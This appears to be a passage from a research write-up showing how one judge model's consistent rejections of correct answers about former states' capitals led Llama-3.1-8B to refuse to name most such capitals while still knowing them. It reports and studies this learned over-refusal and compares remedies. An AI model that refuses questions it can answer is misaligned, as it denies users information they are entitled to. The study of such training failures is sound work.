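When a judge makes errors on one kind of question, the model trained on its verdicts can change how it answers other questions of that kind. One strict judge rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire. Llama-3.1-8B then refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known, even though the questions about them were not in the training data. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the model got 94% of the refused questions right,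 so it had not forgotten the answers.

An experiment showed that those few verdicts were the cause. It took a grader that accepted as many answers as the answer key and changed only its verdicts on the 12 answers. Refusals of former capitals rose from 5% when the grader accepted all 12 to 90% when it rejected all 12. A majority vote of five judges did not solve the problem, because the judges were uncertain about the same thing.

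These experiments varied the judge's strictness and where its errors occurred, but used only coarse verdicts. They suggest that a few coarse labels with a consistent error can do more damage than many scattered mistakes. Yue and Vance recommend checking a judge's rejections for each kind of question before training, since a lost category doesn't show up in overall accuracy or the rate of "I don't know".

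A continuous reward might have prevented this loss. The judge gave a 0.96 probability that "Rome" was the correct capital of the Roman Republic, but rejected the answer because the cut-off was 0.98. If the reward had been the probability, answering would have earned 0.96, well above the 0.5 for "I don't know".

But Yue and Vance had raised the cut-off because, at the ordinary value of 0.5, the judge accepted 70–80% of answers, many of them wrong, and its students learned to answer everything. Rewards equal to these inflated probabilities could well have the same effect, so finer rewards would help only if the judge's probabilities were also accurate.
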